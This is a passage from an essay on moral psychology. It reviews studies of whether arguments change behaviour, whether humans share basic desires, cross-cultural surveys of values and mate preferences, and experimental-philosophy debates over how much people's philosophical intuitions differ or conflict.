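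The students could also watch a video in favour of vegetarianism, so pictures of suffering animals might have influenced them more than the argument did. In a follow-up study, the same researchers gave all the students in several classes an argument for vegetarianism but showed footage of factory farms to only half of them. Attitudes changed about equally in both groups. Meat purchases again fell compared with those of students outside these classes, possibly more among those who saw the footage. Because this comparison was with students outside the classes, it is weaker evidence about purchases than the first study.

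These are the best experiments so far on whether moral arguments affect everyday behaviour, and they count against the claim that reasoning only justifies what people were going to do anyway. They don't show that the students acquired a new final value. Most of them probably disliked cruelty to animals before the class, and may have learned only that producing their lunch involved it. The records also don't cover what the students ate at home.

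Experiments on charity come closer to separating argument from feeling. Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May asked people online to read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child whom donations had helped, both, or an unrelated text. In most versions, participants had a chance of winning money and decided in advance how much of it to give away. Those who read the story gave more than those who read the unrelated text, while those who read only the argument gave little or no more. One would expect this result if arguments work only by triggering feelings.

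But some philosophical arguments do increase donations. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find one. Matthew Lindauer and Singer won with a text about trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds people and is cheap to treat. They ask readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight, and argue that the sight of a child in a poor country must matter at least a small fraction as much. People who read the text gave more than people who read an unrelated one.

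Lindauer, Singer, Greene and others then compared a version of the pond argument with an emotional appeal that used a photograph and description of a child in need. Their version included a debunking argument based on Greene's evolutionary explanation of why people neglect distant victims. The argument and the emotional appeal both raised donations, with no significant difference between them. Combining the two did not clearly raise donations more than either one alone.

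These trials all measure what people do with a small sum soon after reading a page of text, and even the classroom studies cover only a few weeks of meals. Anna changed her mind over several weeks and may give for decades. An argument that has no effect in five minutes might still convince someone who returns to it for years, and someone who donates today may forget the argument within a month. To learn what people would value after long reflection, researchers would have to follow them for much longer and separate the effects of reflection from those of getting older.

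Longer trials would not settle where the donors' motives came from. The trachoma argument relies on the reader's love for her own child, which is about as clear a basic desire as there is. A defender of the desire-based view can say that this love supplied the motive and the argument only redirected it. But the reader loves one particular child, and she gave money to help another whom she will never meet. She may have felt a moment's tenderness towards the second child, or she may have given because she couldn't think of a reason why his sight should count for nothing.

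## How much people differ in their basic desires

The trachoma argument persuades only readers who already love their own children, and Lindauer and Singer could safely assume that most parents do. On the desire-based view, much of what people value should be predictable in the same way. If final values come from basic desires, and all humans evolved the same basic desires, then people everywhere should value much the same things.

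This inference can fail if people's basic desires differ more than it assumes, or if people with the same desires still want incompatible things.

### Why complex motives should be shared

Someone who is afraid notices a threat, stops thinking about food, gets ready to run, and later remembers where it happened. These responses have to work together, and many genes help produce them. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that sexual reproduction would break up such a set of genes if only some people had it.

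A complex motive can develop reliably only if nearly everyone has nearly all the genes for it. Suppose that fear requires particular versions of 20 genes, and that half the copies of each gene in the population are the right version. If we treat each gene as a single coin toss, a child gets all 20 with a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Even if one parent had all 20, mixing them with the other parent's genes would usually break up the set. But if 99.9 per cent of the copies are the right version, the child's probability of getting all 20 is about 98 per cent.

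Yudkowsky's essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* explains how a species could come to share a set of basic desires. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until almost everyone has it. A second gene that works only alongside the first can then spread too. Once several genes depend on the first, most changes to it do more harm than good, so it tends to stay as it is.

Tooby and Cosmides expect genetic differences to make a psychological mechanism stronger or weaker, but not to give some people a mechanism that others lack. They compare the mind to a car engine, which runs a little better or worse if a part is slightly different, but stops if someone radically redesigns one part without changing the rest. Human stomachs likewise vary in size and shape, but practically everyone has one, in the same place and connected to the same organs. The idea that all humans share one basic psychology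 is called the psychic unity of humankind.

They also have to explain why people differ genetically as much as they do, and they propose that the differences protect against disease. Germs that have adapted to one person's proteins have to adapt again to the next person's, much as termites that eat a wooden house can't move on to a brick one with the same layout, although the people inside would hardly notice the difference. On this theory, most heritable differences in personality are side effects of this defence or random genetic noise.

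The argument covers only complex mechanisms, and it has exceptions even there. Men and women differ in many coordinated ways because nearly everyone carries the genes for both designs, and a few genes determine which one develops. The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male, each with its own way of getting mates. A flipped stretch of chromosome keeps more than a hundred of the relevant genes together during reproduction. Nobody has found anything comparable behind human motives.

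A more serious limitation is that shared genes don't guarantee shared desires. An ant larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on how it is fed, and Tooby and Cosmides accept that the same human nature can also produce different people in different surroundings. If Turner is right that genes supply only crude rewards and people learn the rest, psychic unity may apply more to how people acquire desires than to the desires themselves.

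### Mate preferences in 37 cultures

Choice of partner strongly affects reproduction, so similar preferences around the world would be some evidence for shared drives. David Buss's *Sex differences in human mate preferences* (1989) reported answers from 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Women valued a partner's earning capacity more than men did in 36 of the 37 samples, while men generally put more weight on youth and good looks. However, the samples included too few rural, poor and less educated people to represent their countries.

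Buss expected these differences because women bear the costs of pregnancy and breastfeeding. A later review, *Mate Preferences and Their Behavioral Manifestations* (Buss and Schmitt, 2018), claims that men and women should have similar mating psychologies where their ancestors faced the same problems, such as finding a partner who will stay, and different ones where the problems differed.

The apparent size of the difference between the sexes depends on how it is measured. *Genders Differ Dramatically in Evolved Mate Preferences* (University of Texas at Austin, 2015) reports that men and women differed significantly on only five of 19 mate preferences. They did not differ, for instance, in how much they wanted a partner with a pleasing disposition or similar politics. But *Cross-cultural study finds wide gap in what men and women want* (PsyPost, 2015) reports that men's and women's overall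 patterns of preference in the same research overlapped by only 22 per cent.

Both results can be correct. If men's and women's scores on one preference form bell curves whose averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart, the curves overlap by about 69 per cent. If the sexes differ that much on five unrelated preferences, the overlap for all five together is about 37 per cent. Because small differences add up, almost any two groups will look very different if researchers combine enough traits.

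Culture made a large difference to some preferences. *International preferences in selecting mates* (Buss and colleagues, 1990) used almost the same samples and found that each sample had its own order of preferences, with the importance of chastity varying the most. On a scale from 0 to 3, both men and women rated a partner's lack of sexual experience at about 2.5 in China and about 0.3 in Sweden. Locke (2020) notes that culture explained much less of the variation in how people ranked intelligence and earning capacity.

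Preferences can also change within a generation. The University of Texas at Austin's *Growing Economy Sparks Change in Chinese Mating Preferences, Research Shows* (2011) describes surveys of 500 people in China in 1983 and 1,060 in 2008. The 2008 group cared more about a partner's financial prospects. Over those 25 years, China's economy changed much more than its people's genes could have.

Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood reanalysed Buss's data in 1999 and found that some of the sex differences were smaller in countries where women had more power. This would support the idea that women want rich partners only where they can't easily earn money themselves, but later studies mostly haven't confirmed the finding. *Are Sex Differences in Preferences for Physical Attractiveness and Good Earning Capacity* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found little sign of this pattern among 3,073 people from 36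 countries. *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 14,399 people and again found sex differences in preferences for looks, money and age. Couples were closer in age in countries with more gender equality, but equality did not reliably predict the other preferences.

The same study raises a problem for some evolutionary explanations. Buss and Schmitt hold that people adjust their mating strategies to their circumstances, including how common parasites are. This could explain why people who share the same human nature have such different attitudes in China and Sweden. But the theory can fit almost any pattern unless researchers predict in advance which circumstances matter. Walter and colleagues also found that disease prevalence did not reliably predict people's preferences.

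### Rankings of values and motives

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, studied a much wider range of values. People rated several dozen, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researchers grouped the values into ten types and compared the average ratings in 13 national or regional samples, most roughly representative of the population. They then repeated the comparison with about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 countries and 19,000 students from 54.

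The averages were very similar across countries. In all three comparisons, benevolence (honesty, loyalty and helping the people one is close to) ranked first. Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone, including strangers) came next, and power came last. A country's ratings typically correlated at about 0.9 with the average of the other countries, where 1 would mean exactly the same pattern.

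The main exception was in sub-Saharan Africa, where Black African teachers and students put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Their ratings closely resembled one another, so they seem to share a different order of priorities. However, Schwartz and Bardi warn that rating abstract words on a numerical scale doesn't suit everyone. In six samples from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, people's answers did not clearly distinguish some of the ten types of values.

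These results are good evidence that societies broadly agree about which values are important, but weaker evidence that people share basic desires. Schwartz and Bardi think benevolence comes first partly because no group can function unless its members cooperate, so parents and teachers everywhere encourage it. The low rating for power is odd if the wish for status is a basic desire. People may want status without thinking that this desire should guide their lives, in which case the survey measured what they endorse rather than how strongly they desire it.

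Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) asked about drives more directly in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*. Their questionnaire covers motives that evolutionary psychologists consider universal: protecting oneself, avoiding disease, making friends, gaining status, finding a partner, keeping a partner and caring for family. They collected the answers between 2016 and 2020. One co-author's university repository lists 15,885 participants in 41 countries, one fewer than the forty-two cultures in the title. About 61 per cent of the participants were women, and most were young, with an average age of about 25 in the first wave and 29 in the second.

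Earlier results from this project suggest some agreement about priorities. Ahra Ko and colleagues reported in 2020 that people in 27 societies generally rated caring for family and keeping a partner above finding a new one. Countries still differed, but PsyPost reports that the differences did not follow a split between Western and non-Western countries, or between rich and poor ones, and that the researchers don't yet know why people in different places prioritise different motives. The questionnaire can't show whether its list of motives is complete, because participants could only rate the ones on it.

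The psychologist Steven Reiss used surveys to identify people's basic desires. In the 1990s, he and Susan Havercamp asked more than two thousand people how much they agreed with hundreds of statements about their goals, then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements whose answers vary together. Reiss eventually settled on 16 basic desires: power, independence, curiosity, acceptance, order, saving, honour, idealism, social contact, family, status, vengeance, romance, eating, physical activity and tranquillity. He thought that everyone has all 16 but in different strengths, and that most of them, though perhaps not idealism or acceptance, have a genetic basis.

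The method finds the desires in which people vary most noticeably, so it can't detect one that everyone has to the same degree, such as the desire to breathe. Its results also depend on which statements the researchers include, and most of the participants were American. Reiss's 16 desires overlap only partly with the seven motives that Pick and colleagues used or with Panksepp's seven emotional systems, so it is still unclear how many basic desires there are.

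### Differences between neighbours

Schwartz and Bardi compare countries by their averages, and countries can have the same average even if their citizens disagree. Suppose that in every country, 60 per cent of people care more about security than adventure and the rest care more about adventure. The countries' averages could be identical, but two people picked at random would disagree almost half the time. Schwartz and Bardi stress that individuals have quite different priorities, both within and across societies.

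In a study published in 2018, Armin Falk and colleagues measured differences within and between countries. They surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries on traits such as willingness to take risks and willingness to give to good causes. For both of these traits, differences between countries accounted for only about a tenth of the variation, so two people from the same country typically differ about 95 per cent as much as two people picked from anywhere in the world. The 95 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high, because careless or inconsistent survey answers make individuals look more different than they are.

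People also differ greatly in some drives that evolution might seem most likely to have made uniform, such as the wish for children. Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal found in a survey of adults in Michigan that about one in five had no children and did not want any. A defender of psychic unity can reply that our ancestors didn't need this wish, since sexual desire and tenderness towards babies were enough to produce children and keep them alive. That may be right, but it would mean that the wish for children, which is among the most important things in many people's lives, is not a basic desire.

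Sexual desire varies widely within each sex, even though reproduction once depended on it. In a British survey of more than 18,000 people that Anthony Bogaert analysed in 2004, about 1 per cent said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone. Julius Frankenbach and colleagues combined 211 studies in 2022 and found that men's sex drive was stronger than women's by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. If both distributions are bell-shaped, about a quarter of women have a stronger sex drive than the average man.

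People also differ in how much they respond to others' distress. Some people with psychopathic traits can hurt others with little remorse, while a few people give a kidney to a stranger. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 such donors with other volunteers. The donors' right amygdala, a region involved in responding to fear, was larger on average and reacted more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. Earlier studies had found roughly the opposite in psychopathic people. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the two groups lie towards opposite ends of a range, with most people in between.

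In 2019, Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues analysed data from more than a million people and found 99 places in the genome associated with willingness to take risks, each with a tiny effect. Tooby and Cosmides would expect many small influences like these on a shared mechanism, rather than a separate mechanism for thrill-seekers.

They may well be right that people differ mostly in the strength of their drives. But someone whose sympathy is too weak to ever change what she does has the same psychological equipment as the kidney donor only in the sense that a person with very poor hearing has the same ears as a piano tuner. Even if the cause is random genetic noise, her values are no closer to the donor's, so a difference that a biologist calls superficial can be important in ethics.

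### How many profiles a few desires allow

Even moderate differences in strength can produce opposite choices. Suppose that Anna and a colleague are each offered a job in another city. It would bring either of them three more units of status and two fewer units of time with their families. If each person weighs status and family and adds up the result, the value of the move is

3 × (weight of status) − 2 × (weight of family).

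The colleague gives status a weight of 6 and family a weight of 8, so the move is worth 18 − 16 = 2, and he accepts. Anna also gives status a weight of 6 but gives family a weight of 10, so for her the move is worth 18 − 20 = −2, and she turns it down. Both care about the same two things, and both would say that family matters more.

If people share ten basic desires, and each desire can have one of ten strengths, there are 10¹⁰ (10 billion) possible combinations, more than the number of people alive. Everyone could therefore have the same basic desires, but in a different combination of strengths.

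This number is a poor measure of how different people actually are. Two people count as different if one has a curiosity of 6 and the other of 7, or if one person's weights are all exactly twice the other's, although those two would make the same choices. If every strength were equally common and the ten desires varied independently, two random people would have a 28 per cent chance of being within one step of each other on any one desire, and a chance of about 3 in a million of being that close on all ten. In a population of 8 billion, each person would still have about 24,000 others that close to them. Real people probably have more, because most of them are near the middle of each scale.

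The number of possible profiles also depends heavily on how many basic desires we assume and how finely we measure their strength. Four desires with 50 strengths each allow about 6 million profiles, so more than a thousand people would share each one on average. Reiss's 16 desires with 20 strengths each allow more than 10²⁰. Since researchers don't agree on either assumption, we can conclude from this arithmetic that shared desires are compatible with great diversity, but not how much diversity there is.

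### Two kings who want the same city

Even if everyone had exactly the same profile of basic desires, they might still disagree about what should happen. Immanuel Kant made this point in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with a remark attributed to King Francis I of France, that he wanted what his "brother" the Emperor Charles V wanted. Both wanted control of Milan, and they fought over it.

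Kant disagreed with philosophers who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a moral law for all because everyone has it. He replied that each person wants his *own* happiness. If everyone acted on that desire, they would come into conflict, and no law could reconcile all these desires while leaving each unchanged.

The joke works because "wanting Milan" can describe either a type of desire or an outcome. Both kings have the self-indexed desire "that I rule Milan", but each wants an outcome in which he rules the city instead of the other. If each king scores his own rule as 1 and the other's as 0, they rank the two outcomes in exactly opposite order. A psychologist who asked each of them to rate the importance of ruling Milan would still record the same rating for both.

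Hunger, fear and parental love are mostly self-indexed too, but they don't always lead to conflict. Two hungry people can get along when there is plenty to eat, and two lonely people may meet each other's need for company. But people who want to outrank everyone else can't all succeed, however rich their society becomes, because one person can rise in a ranking only if someone else falls.

If both kings had wanted Milan to be peaceful and well fed, no matter who ruled it, either could have satisfied the other's desire by satisfying his own. Philosophers call desires like this agent-neutral, because their content doesn't refer to the person who has them. Agent-neutral desires can still cause conflict. Someone who wants all of Europe to be Catholic and someone who wants all of it to be Protestant may both want everyone to be saved, and they may fight harder than two people who only want to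 rule the same city.

Surveys of values rarely separate the two kinds of desire. When people in dozens of countries rate family as extremely important, nearly all of them probably mean their own family, like the two mothers competing for lifeboat seats.

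## How much people differ in their philosophical intuitions

Surveys of philosophical intuitions can exaggerate how much people disagree, because two people may give opposite answers to a question about right and wrong even though each is drawn to both answers. This is the opposite of the problem with surveys of desires, which can hide a conflict between people who give the same answer.

How much intuitions vary matters for a common argument about value diversity. On the reflection-based view, people build their values from their intuitions. If intuitions vary more than basic desires do, we might expect people who reflect to differ more in their values than people who simply follow their drives.

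To test this, we have to separate differences between groups from disagreement within a group. As with desires, two groups can have the same average even though their members disagree, or different averages even though nearly everyone agrees. Suppose that 95 per cent of people in one town and 90 per cent in the next think it is wrong to break a promise to a dead friend. A large survey would detect the difference, but two people chosen at random, one from each town, would still agree with probability 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

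### The dispute over cultural differences

Philosophers used to consult their own intuitions and assume that other people shared them, but experimental philosophers test this assumption by asking people. In an early and influential study, *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave American undergraduates of different ethnic backgrounds a series of cases about knowledge. In one case, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen and that she has bought a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

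Most philosophers say that Bob only believes it, because he is right by luck. Cases like this are called Gettier cases, after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Of the 66 Western students, 26 per cent said that he really knows, compared with 57 per cent of the 23 East Asian students and 61 per cent of the 23 whose families came from the Indian subcontinent. If such differences are real, a theory of knowledge that fits the intuitions of Western philosophers may describe only how people in their own culture think.

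Even at face value, these figures show a lot of disagreement within each group. Two Western students chosen at random would agree with probability 0.62, two East Asian students with probability 0.51, and one student from each group with probability 0.47. The sample was also very small. It had 23 students, so the margin of error on the 57 per cent is about 20 percentage points in either direction.

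Later researchers could not reproduce the result. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the study of the Buick case, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost collected new answers from four sources, but neither found the cultural difference. In 2017, Edouard Machery and colleagues gave two Gettier cases to people in four cultures, and participants in all four tended to deny that the character had knowledge.

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), Knobe argued that philosophers had drawn the wrong lesson from this research. They were still debating what it would mean if cultures had different intuitions, while experimenters kept finding similar ones. He cited 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants. Some show that odd patterns first found among Western adults also appear elsewhere, or in young children. Others repeated earlier studies of differences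 between men and women. These confirmed one difference, about whether we can know that we are not brains in a vat, but found none on about ten other topics, including the trolley problem.

Knobe accepted that some differences are real. The clearest difference concerned names. In 2004, Machery and colleagues reported that East Asian and Western participants tended to disagree about whom a name refers to when most of what people believe about the person named is false. Several later studies found the same difference.

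Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused Knobe of choosing studies that suited his conclusion. They listed 100 studies by 205 researchers that had found differences, and Knobe cited only four of the papers reporting them. The differences concern intuitions about morality, knowledge, free will and other topics, and are associated with culture, gender, age, religion, personality and style of thinking.

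They also questioned what the failed replications show. All the results that failed to replicate came from two papers, which had attracted attention by attacking the usual methods of philosophy. They knew of no attempts to repeat the cross-cultural and developmental studies that Knobe relied on, so some of those might fail too.

Stich and Machery list studies with a combined sample of more than 40 million people, but they admit that this total is misleading. Without the three largest studies, it drops to about 93,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare. The list gives 39.6 million participants for this project, but that is the number of decisions, and one visitor could make a dozen.

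A count of 100 studies against 30 doesn't settle the dispute either. Stich and Machery searched for studies that found differences, so naturally every study on their list found one. The list includes a paper by Kim and Yuan with "No cross-cultural differences" in its title, and one by Konika Banerjee and colleagues whose title describes moral judgements as "robust" across gender, education, politics and religion. Both studies evidently found some difference, but both teams thought the similarity was more important.

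Large studies can detect differences that hardly matter. If 4,000 men and 4,000 women answer a yes-or-no question, a gap of only 2.2 percentage points, such as 51.1 per cent against 48.9, can be statistically significant. We need to know how large the differences are. Stich and Machery don't give effect sizes for their 100 studies because many of the original papers don't report them. Machery did collect some effect sizes in a 2017 book.

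One item on their list gives a good estimate of how much men and women differ on a moral question. Rebecca Friesdorf, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski combined 40 studies, with 6,100 participants in total, of dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. They separately estimated how strongly people are inclined to reject harmful acts and to choose the best overall outcome. Women were more inclined than men to reject harm, by 0.57 standard deviations, while men were more inclined to choose the best outcome, by only 0.10 standard deviations.

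A difference of 0.57 is not trivial. But if both groups' scores form bell curves, the curves overlap by about 78 per cent, so we could not reliably guess someone's sex from their answers. For the inclination to choose the best outcome, the overlap is about 96 per cent.

*Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe's reply to Stich and Machery, looks more closely at some of the differences they had cited. One study compared how people in several societies judge side effects. Americans usually say that a company boss who harms people as a side effect did so intentionally, but that a boss who helps people as a side effect did not. The pattern was different in Samoa and Vanuatu, where the story was about a High Chief. The researchers then told some participants there that the man was a commoner, and these participants were much less likely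 to call his help intentional. People in Samoa and Vanuatu apparently had much the same idea of intention as Americans, but a more respectful view of chiefs.

Knobe also discussed a study, led by Florian Cova, of more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. Participants imagined disagreeing with someone about whether a thing was beautiful. The share who thought one of the two had to be right varied by region, but this was the least popular answer in every region.

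Knobe conceded that philosophers' intuitions sometimes differ from everybody else's. Stich and Machery had noted that professional philosophers are a demographic group too, and an unusual one. For example, many philosophers think that whether a person knows something depends partly on how much she would lose if she were wrong. David Rose and colleagues tested 3,530 people in 19 countries and found almost no sign of this intuition anywhere. The difference between philosophers and other people makes the similarity between ordinary people in so many countries more striking.

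He also suggested that culture might have little influence on the intuitions he had reviewed because parents hardly ever talk to their children about Gettier cases. They do talk about morality and religion, so culture may well shape intuitions about those more directly. If so, agreement about Bob and the Buick doesn't show that people also agree about what matters in life. Haidt and colleagues found the kind of difference that Knobe's suggestion would lead us to expect. Richer and poorer participants agreed that eating a dead pet harms nobody but disagreed about whether it is a matter of taste.

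The early claim of a large cultural difference in judgements about knowledge therefore looks mistaken. Some group differences in moral intuitions are real, but the well-measured ones are mostly small or moderate. People within each group also disagree with one another, so the limited size of the differences between groups is not good evidence that people agree.

### Disagreement within groups

People from the same region often have different philosophical intuitions. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues asked 5,268 people in about twenty countries about free will. One question described a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything, including people's decisions. Roughly half of the participants said that a person in this universe could still have free will, and the other half said that they could not. The proportions were similar in every region of the world. Knobe cites the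 study as evidence that intuitions are robust. It is evidence that they are similar across groups, but two people from the same region would agree only about half the time.

A shared education doesn't remove such disagreement either. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers which views they accepted or leaned towards. On what makes actions right, 37 per cent chose virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32 per cent deontology (which starts from duties and rights), and 31 per cent consequentialism. Moral realism was favoured by 62 per cent and rejected by 26 per cent, while the rest gave other answers.

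The philosophers agreed more about some cases. In the simple trolley case, 63 per cent said they would divert the trolley and 13 per cent said they would not. In the footbridge case, 22 per cent said they would push the man and 56 per cent said they would not. The rest were undecided, rejected the question, or gave another answer.

This survey measures the opinions of people who have spent years studying arguments, so it doesn't measure intuitions directly. A philosopher may find it obvious that nobody should push the man and still conclude from her theory that somebody should. But the survey counts against the idea that disagreement about ethics is mainly between cultures. The respondents still disagreed, though most of them worked in English-speaking countries or in Europe, had studied many of the same books, and knew the arguments on the other side.

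The largest study of ordinary people's views on the trolley cases is by Edmond Awad and colleagues, who published 70,000 responses from 42 countries in 2020. They asked about diverting the trolley, pushing the man off the footbridge, and diverting the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will stop only if it hits a man standing on the loop. Overall, 81 per cent of participants accepted sacrificing one person in the simple diversion case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case.

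In every country, people accepted diverting the trolley most readily and pushing the man least readily. Very few people can have learned this order from their parents, so it is fairly good evidence that people around the world respond to the same features of these cases. However, the participants were volunteers who found the Moral Machine website, and people who enjoy such games are probably younger and better educated than others in their country.

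The share of people who accepted a sacrifice varied considerably between countries. It was lower where people find it hard to make new friends or leave old ones, as in parts of East Asia. Awad and colleagues suggest that someone who refuses to sacrifice a person looks like a trustworthy friend, and that this matters more to people who can't easily replace their friends. If they are right, a basic desire to be trusted influences how people answer a question in moral philosophy.

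Some disagreement within groups is associated with personality. In a 2009 study, Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely asked 58 people about a man who commits a crime in a universe where earlier events determine everything. Extraverts were more likely than introverts to say the man acted freely and was responsible. In other studies, they found that people more open to new experiences were more likely to deny that moral questions have objectively correct answers.

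Personality is partly heritable, so these results suggest that temperament influences people's philosophical views as well as their desires. But the early studies used very small samples. When Feltz and Cokely later combined a decade of research on extraversion and free will, they still found a connection, but it was modest. Even a correlation of 0.3, fairly large for this kind of research, would explain only 9 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and the reasons for most of the variation remain unknown.

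All these researchers asked about difficult cases, but Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked at simpler judgements in a 2019 study. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for passages about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 cases in which a passage made clear whether people in the society thought the behaviour was good or bad, and in 961 of them people thought it was good. The exception was in the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that he was not afraid of others.

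The researchers did not find all seven judgements in every society, but this may be because an anthropologist studying canoes or weddings had no reason to write about property. More importantly, the 962 cases describe societies rather than individuals. An anthropologist who writes that the villagers admire bravery may not mention the villager who thinks it is foolish. The study shows that societies hardly ever condemn these kinds of cooperation, but it does not show what their members do when they have to choose between a relative and the group, or between returning a favour and dividing things fairly.

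### Whether each person has both intuitions

If people agree that helping relatives and dealing fairly are both good, many of their disagreements may come from cases where the two conflict. For example, Anna and her brother could both feel that they owe more to their own family and that a distant child's life matters just as much. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe (2026) proposes that something like this explains why people split on many philosophical questions.

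When a question divides people in half, Knobe thinks that most of them have intuitions on both sides, whereas the usual interpretation is that half have one intuition and half have the opposite one. On his view, one mental process produces an intuition in favour of an answer, another produces an intuition against it, and something else settles which answer the person gives. In the footbridge case, for example, a person may see that pushing the man would save more lives and also feel that pushing someone to his death is wrong in itself. If she has to choose, she picks one answer, but the other still seems right to her.

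A yes-or-no survey can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose everyone in one country feels a pull of about 10 units towards pushing the man and about 10 units against it, with tiny differences between people. Half of them will say yes. In a second country, half the people feel a pull of 10 towards pushing and none against, while the other half feel the reverse. The survey results are identical, although people in the first country have nearly the same intuitions and people in the second are split into two groups with opposite ones.

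In Knobe's main example, a town with a lot of loud parties bans making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person. A woman comes home late and sings to herself so quietly that hardly anyone could hear. She has broken the rule as written but done nothing it was meant to prevent. Brian Flanagan and colleagues gave each participant four cases in which a rule's wording and its purpose conflict. Very few participants consistently followed either the wording or the purpose.

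This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Knobe considers the possibility that a person has only one intuition about each case, with a 65 per cent chance that it favours the wording. If the four cases are independent, the person has about an 18 per cent chance of following the wording every time and about a 1.5 per cent chance of following the purpose every time. So about 80 per cent of people would give mixed answers even if nobody had two intuitions about the same case.

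A better test lets people express both intuitions. Oisín Deery and colleagues asked participants separately how far they agreed with statements that free will is compatible with determinism and with statements that it is not. Most agreed with both kinds. However, people who agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other, which may be partly because some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements whatever their content.

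In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, an owner replaces every plank of a ship over many years, and then someone builds a second ship from the old planks. Rose and colleagues required people in 22 countries to choose which ship was the original. Almost everywhere, a substantial minority disagreed with the majority. In 13 of the 25 samples, between 60 and 70 per cent chose the repaired ship. Vilius Dranseika also allowed people to answer that it makes sense to call either ship the original, and most of them did. Some explained that they could completely see both sides.

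Knobe describes how the wish to coordinate with others might determine which answer people give when they can't choose both. Hannikainen and colleagues told participants they could win money by giving the same answer as another person about whether someone had broken a rule. Participants then followed the wording of the rule more often, presumably because they could more easily guess that the other person would do so too. Their intuitions about the rule probably hadn't changed.

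A person's style of thinking may be another influence. People who do well on trick arithmetic questions, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, are more likely to deny that free will is possible in a deterministic universe. Knobe suspects that they also have the opposite intuition but may be quicker to distrust it.

Knobe offers the same explanation for differences between men and women in dilemmas about sacrifice. Men presumably also feel that it is wrong to push the man, but respond differently to the conflict between their intuitions. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because Friesdorf and colleagues estimated that women's inclination to reject harm is stronger than men's. Men and women could have the same two intuitions but differ in how strongly they feel one of them, even before they make a choice.

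Knobe calls the evidence for his proposal "moderate" and limits it to questions that philosophers have long debated. He does not claim, for example, that people have conflicting intuitions about whether torturing innocent children is wrong. He also expects to find cases where people's intuitions do differ. For instance, John Protzko and colleagues asked whether someone's obligations would go with her brain or stay with her body if she swapped brains with another person. People with less education were more likely to say the obligations stay with the body, perhaps because they knew less about what the brain does.

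The best evidence that individuals have conflicting intuitions about a single question concerns free will and whether a ship remains the same ship after its parts are replaced. These topics have little to do with what anyone ultimately values. Individuals plausibly have conflicting intuitions about moral questions too, since most people who would push a man off a footbridge to save five others find the idea horrible, but researchers still need to test this across a wider range of cases.

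If the proposal holds for moral questions, people can share their intuitions and still reach different verdicts. Anna's brother would then feel much the same pull from the claims of distant strangers as she does, but decide against it. Shared desires can likewise lead to different choices, as when Anna turned down a job that her colleague accepted.

### Do intuitions vary more than desires?

The argument that people differ more in their philosophical intuitions than in their basic desires usually starts from figures like those above. Almost everyone wants food, safety, friends and a family that is doing well, and Schwartz and Bardi found that a typical country ranks values in nearly the same order as the rest of the world. But philosophical questions often divide people about evenly. The table applies the agreement measure to some of these questions. The figures for philosophers leave out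 anyone who didn't choose one of the listed views.

| Question | Who answered | Split (per cent) | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley? | Public, 42 countries | 81 / 19 | 0.69 |
| Divert it onto the loop? | Public, 42 countries | 72 / 28 | 0.60 |
| Push the man? | Public, 42 countries | 51 / 49 | 0.50 |
| Free will in a deterministic universe? | Public, about 20 countries | about 50 / 50 | 0.50 |
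| Divert the trolley? | Philosophers | 83 / 17 | 0.72 |
| Push the man? | Philosophers | 28 / 72 | 0.60 |
| Is moral realism true? | Philosophers | 70 / 30 | 0.58 |
| Which theory of right action? | Philosophers | 37 / 32 / 31 | 0.34 |

With three possible answers, the chance that two randomly chosen philosophers agree can't be lower than one in three, so philosophers are almost as divided about theories of right action as they could be. The figure is approximate because some of them accepted more than one theory. Philosophers agree somewhat more about the footbridge case than the public does, but this comparison is rough because the two surveys used different wording and response options.

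These numbers are much lower than the 0.98 we would get if 99 per cent of parents said they want their children to be safe, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers chose the questions in very different ways. Philosophers discuss the footbridge because it divides people. Researchers don't run surveys in 42 countries on questions almost everyone would answer the same way, such as whether it is wrong to drown a child for fun. Psychologists who study motives, by contrast, want a list of motives that apply to everyone.

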